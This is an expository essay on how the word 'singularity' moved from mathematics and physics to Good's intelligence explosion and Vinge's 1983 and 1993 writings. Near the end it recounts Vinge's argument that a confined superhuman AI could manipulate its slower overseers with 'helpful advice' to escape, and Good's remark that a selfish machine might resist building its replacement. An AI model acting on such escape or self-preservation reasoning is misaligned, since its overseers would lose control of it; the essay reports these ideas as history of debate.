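# How the word "singularity" came to mean humans merging with technology

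## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a proposed break in human history, when technology changes life so deeply that people before it can say very little about what comes after. Mathematicians and physicists had long used the word "singularity" for other things before anyone applied it to the human future. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist, did the most to spread the new use. Vinge set out the idea in essays of 1983 and 1993, and Kurzweil's books brought it to a wide public. Writers on the subject mostly agree that the word refers to a break of this kind, but they disagree about what the break consists of.

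Two articles from 2026 define the singularity differently. In August, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point at which humankind can no longer keep up with how fast artificial intelligence improves itself. In November, Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, which a Croatian newspaper reprinted from Popular Mechanics, defined it as the time when man and machine merge. These are different events, because an AI could improve itself past anyone's understanding without any change in human biology, and people could wire their brains to computers without any machine redesigning itself. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, a newspaper explainer from July 2026, includes both a loop of machines designing better machines and a merging of human and machine intelligence by around 2045.

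Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, however it comes about. Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising human intellect with tools, networks or interfaces instead of building a separate artificial mind. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Amplification is one conceivable route to superhuman intelligence, so the two meanings of "singularity" partly overlap, which helps explain how the word could shift from one to the other.

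The older senses of "singularity" come from mathematics and from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. *Megvan a dátum* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, defines the singularity as the union of human and artificial intelligence and wrongly traces the term to quantum physics.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. A simple example is 1/x at x = 0. When x is 0.1 the function equals 10, when x is 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at zero it has no value. If x represents time, a function like this has a finite-time singularity, meaning that the quantity it describes would become infinite at a definite date.

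Exponential growth never produces a singularity. Its equation is dx/dt = kx, which means the quantity grows in proportion to its own size and its percentage growth rate stays constant. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value, and it is finite at every finite time t. If growth is instead proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx², the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The solution is then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). As t approaches 1/(kx₀), the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit.

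With a starting value of 1 and k = 0.1, the two equations give these values:

| Years elapsed | dx/dt = 0.1x | dx/dt = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |
| 100 | 22,026 | −0.11 |

Doubling times show where the difference comes from. The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years, forever, so an infinite number of doublings would take an infinite time. The other quantity needs 5 years for its first doubling, 2.5 for the second, 1.25 for the third, and so on, and that whole endless series adds up to 10 years. (The negative number in the last row is what the formula returns if one carries on past the singularity. For a population or a stock of machines it means nothing.)

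### The population formula of 1960

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, made the best-known forecast of this type. It fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population, and the formula went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot all worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

Von Foerster and his colleagues started from the standard model of a crowded population, in which the growth rate per head falls as numbers rise. This model produces an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. The researchers suspected that humans were different because humans communicate. People form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature, so a bigger population might be better at overcoming its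 environment. They therefore let the growth rate per head *rise* with population size, and estimated from the data how steeply it rose.

The data were 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit made total growth proportional to the population raised to the power 2.01, which is very nearly the square law above. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the abstract of a mathematician's talk, describes the model in the same way, as one that predicts blow-up in finite time. Solved for the population N, the formula is

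N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.990

where τ (tau) is the number of years left until the date 2026.87. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent. For 1900, τ is 126.87 and the formula gives 1.48 billion people; demographers usually put the figure at around 1.6 billion, so the miss is about what the paper would lead one to expect.

The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, but the paper's margin of error was plus or minus five and a half years, so the exact day was showmanship. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that some commentators took the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek. The paper does contain jokes, such as its prediction that the great-great-grandchildren of 1960 would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." But the mathematics is sound apart from a slip or two, such as giving the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining when the paper's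 own equation yields 0.503. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

IBTimes UK reports that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographic projections, and that the real population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms says the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. These accounts are compatible because the two curves were very close together at that time. They then separated quickly. The formula passed 8 billion in late 2003 and 10.3 billion around the start of 2009. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection given in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) has it peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining. The formula gives 179 billion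 people a year before doomsday and about 62 trillion on the day before, which is roughly two square metres of land per person by the paper's estimate of the world's land area.

The predicted date passed without a collapse. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's remark that the population growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, very soon after the paper appeared. The model depended on the growth rate per head continuing to rise, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 99 percent one year before the predicted date, but families were having fewer children.

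The predicted date is also open to doubt. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post on the model, reports that the model still matches the historical data reasonably well with doomsday moved to about 2100 and the exponent raised from 0.99 to 1.17. This match was judged by eye, whereas the original fit was statistical, but it suggests that past data constrain the date of a blow-up less tightly than a margin of five and a half years implies.

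So the infinity existed only in the equation. A finite-time singularity in a model of something physical is best read as a sign that the model will fail at or before that date, because some quantity it leaves out will begin to matter. The paper still has a place in the history of the word because it uses the phrase "interesting singularity" for the point its formula puts at about 2027. By 1960, then, a scientific journal had printed a date for a singularity in human affairs, in the strict mathematical sense, that involved neither intelligent machines nor humans merging with them.

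Press reports have gotten the mathematics wrong. UA.News calls the model exponential, and Origo says the population grows "exponentially" to infinity. If growth had been exponential, there would have been no doomsday to predict. Likewise, an exponential curve in a technology forecast contains no singularity of this kind, however steep it looks on a chart.

### Essential singularities and Maxwell's watershed

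Functions do not simply rise to infinity near every mathematical singularity. In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part), an *essential* singularity is an isolated point near which a function neither approaches a single value nor grows without limit from every direction. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. Its value is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at z = −0.1, and in any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it takes every complex value except zero infinitely often. Almost nothing can therefore be inferred about the function's value from knowing that z is close to such a point.

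Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have spoken of an "essential singularity" in the history of the human race. The technical sense would suit a claim about unpredictability well, but he may only have been using a mathematician's figure of speech, with "essential" meaning little more than "fundamental".

In an 1873 essay, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell connected singularities with unpredictability. His "singular points", as Transpolitica quotes him, are situations in which influences too small for a finite being to take account of can produce results of the greatest importance. His examples include a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, and a single spore that blights the potatoes. He also described someone on a watershed, where prediction becomes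 impossible because an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys the person descends into.

In Maxwell's cases, every quantity stays finite, and the laws of motion still hold at the top of the ridge. An observer may know both valleys well but lack a measurement precise enough to predict which one the rock will reach. This ignorance is more limited than when a formula has no value, and it leaves room for action, since a small push at the right moment can decide the outcome. Von Foerster's curve allows no such choice as long as one accepts its assumptions.

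### The centre of a black hole and its edge

A black hole is what remains when an object collapses completely under its own gravity. People talking about the future have drawn on two of its features, which are easy to confuse. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971) explained the difference in *Introducing the black hole*, an article in the magazine *Physics Today*.

In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild worked out the geometry of the simplest black hole, one that does not rotate. His solution contains the factor 1 − 2m/r, where r measures distance from the centre and m is the mass expressed as a length (1.47 kilometres for the Sun). The formula appears to have two singularities. At r = 2m, about 3 kilometres for a black hole with the Sun's mass, the factor is zero, and another term that divides by it becomes infinite. At r = 0, the fraction 2m/r becomes infinite.

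Of the singularities at r = 2m and r = 0, only the second is physical. The first results from the choice of coordinates, much as lines of longitude meet at the North Pole though nothing is wrong with the ground there. It disappears in better coordinates, and the curvature of spacetime at that radius is finite. Towards r = 0, the curvature rises without limit in any coordinates. This is the gravitational singularity, where general relativity no longer makes predictions. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of Kurzweil's most recent book on the technological singularity, describes the gravitational one as a place where "the laws of physics do not apply". It is safer to say that the known laws fail there, since a better theory of gravity might succeed.

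The surface at r = 2m is the event horizon. General relativity works there without difficulty, and it predicts that light sent straight outwards escapes from just above the horizon but never from below it. According to Ruffini and Wheeler, a distant observer watching a star collapse sees it approach the horizon but never cross. The remaining gap shrinks exponentially, with a characteristic time of about ten microseconds for one solar mass. Someone falling in with the star does cross the horizon. Once inside, he cannot stay at a fixed distance from the centre, and he reaches it in a very short time by his own watch.

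The theory can still describe much of the region hidden behind the horizon, but it breaks down at the singularity. A forecaster who borrows from black holes has to choose between the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, chose the horizon, saying that a person falling in would "glide over" it and find that everything still seemed the same as before. In 1983, Vinge chose the singularity at the centre, although he wanted to describe a future that nobody on this side can see into, which fits the horizon better.

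## Von Neumann's remark and Good's intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1965

The source for von Neumann's "essential singularity" is a single sentence by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked with him at Los Alamos. In *John von Neumann*, a long tribute written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, who had died in February 1957, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

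Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not record who said what. In the sentence before the one about the singularity, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. The singularity sentence has no quotation marks. It is Ulam's paraphrase, and the word "singularity" may have been Ulam's. The papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a first draft, which Ulam sent to J. Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 with a warning that he had written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word". Ulam changed some phrases before publication but left the singularity sentence unchanged.

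On the next page Ulam used a second term from complex analysis. He wrote that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Continuation along a line stops at a singularity. Ulam may not have intended the connection, but the two terms fit together well if "singularity" was a metaphor for the point where extrapolating from history stops working.

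Ulam did not say which technology he and von Neumann had in mind. Elsewhere in the tribute, he reported von Neumann's strong belief that nuclear energy would change society more profoundly than any earlier discovery. He discussed von Neumann's work on computers and automata about thirty pages after the singularity remark. So the remark is weak evidence that von Neumann foresaw superhuman machines, and it does not mention people merging with them. Vinge, who later tied the word to superhuman intelligence, conceded in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of "normal progress".

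### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism and worked on it for several years before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

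In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He added that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Later writers call this loop, in which a system improves its own ability to make improvements, recursive self-improvement.

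The essay also described a biological fallback, which relied on breeding people and not on joining them to machines. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good wrote, the main hope for an explosive development in science and the arts would lie in "specially bred men and women". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and added that bred geniuses might remove it if it did.

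The famous version came in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of the paper concerns the brain, memory and the physical representation of meaning, because Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. The argument about an explosion takes up only a few sentences. Good reasoned as follows:

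1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

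Step 3 is fairly secure. If humans designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than any human, it should be able to design a better machine than they could, and so one better than itself. This assumes that a better machine is possible and that the humans had already done their best. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. None of Good's premises concerns the size of the improvements, so machines could keep improving forever without passing a low limit. In the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, for example, every number is larger than the one before, but none reaches 2.

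The proviso in step 5 concerns who benefits from the explosion, since a disobedient machine could set one off too. Good's wording is slightly circular, because people would depend on the machine's cooperation to learn how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, as the long extract in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* shows. Writers who quote him often drop the proviso, according to Gizmodo. For example, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, end their quotation with a full stop just before it.

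Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). This is close to what Ulam had written, but Good did not call the event a singularity.

### How large each improvement has to be

A simple model shows the missing premise. Suppose the first machine-designed generation gains one unit of ability, and each later gain is r times the previous one. After n generations the total gain is (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or n when r = 1.

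| Generations | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 45,497 |

With a ratio of 1.2, the total gain grows without limit, while with 0.8 the machines keep improving forever but the total never exceeds five times the first gain. An observer who saw only the first two or three generations, with some measurement error, could easily confuse the two cases. If the first gain were as large as the gap between an average person and a great scientist, five such gains would still leave humans far behind.

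The ratio rises with how much more a better machine can accomplish as a designer, and falls with how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each gain would make the next one 1.5 times as large if the problem stayed equally hard. If the effort needed per unit of gain rises by a factor of 1.25, the ratio is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. If the effort rises by a factor of 1.875, the ratio is 0.8, even though the machines are just as good at turning ability into design work. Inputs other than design matter too, because a brilliant designer may still have to wait for chips, electricity or experimental results.

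The table counts generations, not years. If every generation takes a year, a ratio of 1.2 gives exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into five years, and the total gain becomes infinite at the end of the fifth year. This is a finite-time singularity, like the one in von Foerster's population formula.

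Defenders of the intelligence explosion disagree about what kind of growth it involves. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He says that most authors therefore assume faster than exponential growth. In a model of Bostrom's from 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Good made a much weaker claim in 1962, when he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". An objection to infinite growth could therefore be correct without refuting Good's claim.

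### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, mainly disputes the assumption that rapid growth would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

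His chip figures can also support the other side. If the pace of doubling held steady while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of output. Davidson and colleagues also report a figure of about five, from historical data on computing power per dollar.

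This comparison matters more for a feedback loop than the fall in productivity does. Davidson and colleagues argue that progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output. When AI does the research, the output becomes the next round's input, so the next doubling arrives sooner than the last. Human research has no such loop, because a better chip does not by itself produce more chip designers. The figure of five somewhat overstates the loop's strength, since it includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. Davidson and colleagues accept that counting only cognitive work would lower the figure, but they still expect it to exceed one.

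For software, they cite an estimate that output doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. (This 1.2 is not the ratio in the table above. Here, a value below one means that each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress need not stop at a fixed ceiling.) Because the range includes values both above and below one, it is unclear from the estimate whether software progress would accelerate. They put the chance that it would at about 50 percent.

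Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. If the ratio in the small model starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 with each generation, the gains grow until the fifth generation, then shrink, and the total levels off at about 15. Someone who measured the ratio early on would find a real acceleration but would be wrong to project it forward.

Chalmers's *The Singularity*, a philosopher's defence of Good's argument, avoids this outcome with a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence *always* bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than an average person, helped produce the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries.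 That seems right, since Chalmers's example makes a ratio above one believable at the start, but an intelligence explosion needs the ratio to stay above one for a long time.

### Bottlenecks

Even if good ideas remained plentiful, a single slow step could hold up the whole process. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can become faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. The physical side of computing has many slow steps, including mining materials, building factories and generating power. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay had already suggested that some problems might long remain unsolved even with a very good artificial intelligence, and that human scientists might draw on experiences nobody could translate into machine language. The editor gave psychical research as an example.

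Davidson and colleagues answer by dividing the feedback into three loops. If a lack of computing power stalls software progress, AI systems can work on better chips, and eventually robots can build more factories.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other non-hardware techniques | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% |
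| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

They expect the loops to start in this order and to add to one another. They estimate about a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and about a 90 percent chance that all three would. These estimates are judgements informed by data on past research, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

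The reply is a good one against the claim that a bottleneck would end the process, but it gives up some of the speed. An explosion that has to wait for factories would begin over years, not days. Delays also bear on the mathematics. If every generation needed at least three months of training, no finite period could contain infinitely many generations, and growth could never reach infinity on a date. It could still be very fast: at a ratio of 1.2, twenty generations would take five years and produce the 187 units in the first table. (Davidson and colleagues think that AI might shorten the delays.)

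They also expect physical limits to end this change, though it would be enormous. They estimate that software improvements could multiply effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by about 10¹³ before running out. If past patterns hold, that equals roughly four jumps as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### A single scale of intelligence

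Good wrote as if machines could be ranked from less to more intelligent. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity, in people or in machines. Thorstad grants that it is for the sake of argument, but asks what it would mean to measure it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor count, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

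Thorstad prefers to look at performance, and cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. On the standard Elo scale used in chess, however, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so steadily adding points multiplies the odds. The same progress looks linear if one plots ratings and exponential if one plots odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but supports his complaint that claims about the growth of intelligence mean little until someone specifies the scale.

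One reply is to make the argument without the concept of general intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion by its outcome, a fairly rapid transition from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Thorstad acknowledges that Chalmers, too, could replace "intelligence" with another term, such as the capacity to design machines. The loop would then require only that each machine be better at designing machines than the one before it.

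This preserves the feedback but weakens the conclusion. Good claimed that human intelligence in general would fall behind, but a machine could become extraordinarily good at designing its successors while remaining mediocre at diplomacy or medicine. The problem is easy to miss under his definition, because a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual activity is good at diplomacy too. For a machine that starts with a narrower range of abilities, one would have to show that skill at design leads to the others.

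By 1965, Ulam had written of a singularity without giving intelligent machines as its cause. Good had described how such machines would transform society, but he did not call the event a singularity. Vinge connected the word to intelligent machines, and Chalmers later wrote that Good's intelligence explosion was "now often known as" the singularity.

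## Vinge's definition, 1982 to 1993

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and had published science fiction since 1965, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Wired (2012) that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan were also on the panel. The evidence for what he said there is his own recollection many years later. Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists no printed use of the word in this sense before January 1983, and its editors are still looking for an earlier example.

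The dictionary quotes a 2001 interview in the magazine Locus, in which Vinge reconstructed his reasoning. He said that if anyone produced an intelligence equal to a human one, things would very soon be very different, and the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". This argument assumes less than Good's explosion, which needs a long series of improvements, each large enough to keep the series going. People can often guess at future inventions because other people will make them, and they would lose that advantage as soon as something else had the most important ideas.

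Vinge remembered two doubts from the conference. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, he recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said that someone taking part would find the transition smooth and intelligible, and that he intended to "ride that curve" himself. Vinge (1998) mentions in passing in *Singularity* that an audience member thought one version of the event, in which humanity and its technology form a single larger organism, had already happened centuries ago. Both objectors saw people as participants in the change rather than spectators.

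Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, came out in 1966 and was about intelligence amplification. He told Blaschke that its ending mentioned some of the consequences of what he later called the singularity.

### The Omni column of 1983

Vinge put the idea in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the magazine Omni. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the long extracts that Transpolitica gives, he begins by saying that a stone wall blocks any clear view of the future, not very far down the road. Something drastic happens to a species at humanity's stage of development, he wrote, and this might explain why the universe seems so empty of other intelligence. Nuclear war or disease could also explain the emptiness. But he thought technical progress made a species'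 future more unknowable than anything else did, because people were now speeding up the evolution of intelligence. Human intelligence took millions of years to evolve, and people would bring about an equivalent advance in a fraction of that time. They would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", and the world would pass far beyond human understanding.

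Astronomers' failure to see other civilisations is weak evidence of a wall ahead, because a civilisation that nobody on Earth could understand might still be visible. Vinge came to a similar view. In replies to critics in 1998, he wrote that intelligence destroying itself would explain the silence better than the singularity does.

The rest of the argument depends on neither astronomy nor computers. Vinge wrote that nobody could yet predict the exact means of creating greater intelligence and that the means was "not important". He thought that whether people worked in "silicon or DNA" would have little effect on the ultimate results. He did not explain what he meant by DNA, but breeding or genetic engineering would fit, and either would produce a greater mind without any machine intelligence. The phrase presents silicon and biology as alternatives and does not mention merging them.

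Later summaries often lose this. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* reports that in the column Vinge gave the name to the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine, which is Good's phrase and only half of what Vinge wrote. (It also dates the column to 1993.)

Vinge also had a professional reason to care about the wall. He wrote hard science fiction, which tries to extrapolate from real science, and he liked stories on the scale of galactic empires. If greater minds were only decades away, such empires would belong to beings that neither he nor his readers could understand. In the column, he complained that this made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between.

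The war is a plot device to hold technology back. Vinge told Blaschke that his own later device was the "Zones" of his space operas *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, which let him restrict progress as much as a story required. He added that you can often see where other writers of hard science fiction have kept superhuman minds away or offstage so that their characters can stay on a human scale.

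The writer's difficulty is real, but it is weaker evidence than Vinge took it to be. A novelist has to supply motives, conversations and daily life, and may fail at all of them even where a forecaster could still say something true about, for instance, how much energy is available. The difficulty may also reflect faster change in general. Vinge told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that did not come true for twenty or thirty years. By 1993 he thought a new idea took more like eighteen months to reach the wider culture, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

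### Testing the black-hole comparison

In the column, Vinge called the transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Known theory fails at the center, but the event horizon blocks the view inside, and Vinge seems to have wanted both ideas. In a 1998 reply, he explained that he had borrowed the word from general relativity for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He also said that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he meant. Ten years later he told Orban that he favored the event horizon meaning more strongly than most people did.

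Models can fail in history as they do in physics, but in a weaker sense. The equations of general relativity show where the theory stops working, and Vinge's argument has no equivalent. In 1998 he accepted that his singularity does not make anything infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He expected models to fail because people have fitted all of them to a world in which humans do the inventing. A model of economic growth based on the last two centuries, for example, assumes that researchers are people, who need twenty years or more to grow up and train. If that stops being true, the model may go badly wrong while others, such as the laws of thermodynamics, still hold.

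The event horizon is an awkward analogy for Vinge's claim that we can't see past the singularity. Signals can't escape from inside a horizon, but physicists can still infer what happens there because general relativity still works. Forecasters never receive signals from the future, with or without superhuman minds, so they can only infer what will happen. Vinge feared that inference would fail too. His image of a wall therefore comes from the horizon, but his reason for it resembles the problem at the black hole's centre, where general relativity breaks down.

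An event horizon also stays in place when an outside observer moves closer, whereas a limit on forecasting usually shifts as time passes. People in 2020 could say more about 2030 than people in 1983 could. A better comparison may be the horizon at sea, which recedes as a ship sails towards it. If greater intelligence arrived gradually, each generation might see far enough ahead to keep going, and nobody would ever reach the limit.

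Moravec's objection fits the event horizon of a black hole, which a person can fall through without noticing. Similarly, people whose intelligence rose along with everyone else's might understand the transition, and it would be impenetrable only to those who stayed as they were. Vinge largely conceded this to Orban, saying that his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter themselves on the way. The objection does not fit the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives no answer for any observer.

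The last feature people might borrow from black holes is that nothing returns from inside the horizon. This physics supports neither of Vinge's views about human control. He expected humans to lose control for good, and his reasons were the speed of the change and competition between people. He also said in the 2008 interview that if the transition took years, what humanity did in the meantime would affect the outcome.

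### The paper for NASA

In March 1993 Vinge presented a longer argument at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* opens by forecasting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. The paper names four possible means, although Vinge had called the means unimportant in his earlier column.

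| Route | What becomes superhumanly intelligent | Part that humans play |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A computer that is "awake" | They build it |
| Networks | A large computer network, possibly together with its users | They may be components of the new mind |
| Interfaces | People in very close contact with computers | They become superhuman with the computer's help |
| Biology | People with an improved natural intellect | They become superhuman without a computer |

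Only the first route clearly leaves humans outside the new mind. Vinge put the network's users in brackets, so it is hard to tell how much he thought they would contribute.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason to expect the event, since if one failed, the others would remain open. For example, if the four routes were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. The benefit of having four routes is smaller than this calculation suggests because they are not independent. He pointed out that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a hardware setback could delay all three.

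Vinge also based his dates on hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. To keep his own deadline from moving, Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

In the same paper he described an August 1992 workshop where participants disagreed about how far computers were from the raw power of a human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would take about 20 years to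 close and the larger one about 66.

Vinge's window is close to the majority's dates for hardware parity with the brain. But he also expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so that machines would become self-aware only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain. By that reasoning, the window for the AI route should have been later than the dates for hardware parity. His dates are easier to defend if they cover all four routes, because a person and a computer can form a close partnership before any machine is as powerful as a brain.

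Vinge described the runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would run such experiments faster still, and could produce a yet more intelligent successor in less time than the previous step took. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century. He called this an "exponential runaway", though a process whose steps keep getting shorter could well be faster than exponential.

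Vinge thought the event that triggered the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. He did not think governments could prevent the singularity, even if all of them understood the threat. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures someone else makes it first.

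### Weak and strong superhumanity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the masters. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely invent "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

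Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed *weak* superhumanity. *Strong* superhumanity would differ in the quality of its thought. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. He thought writing rules into the machine would not solve the problem either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

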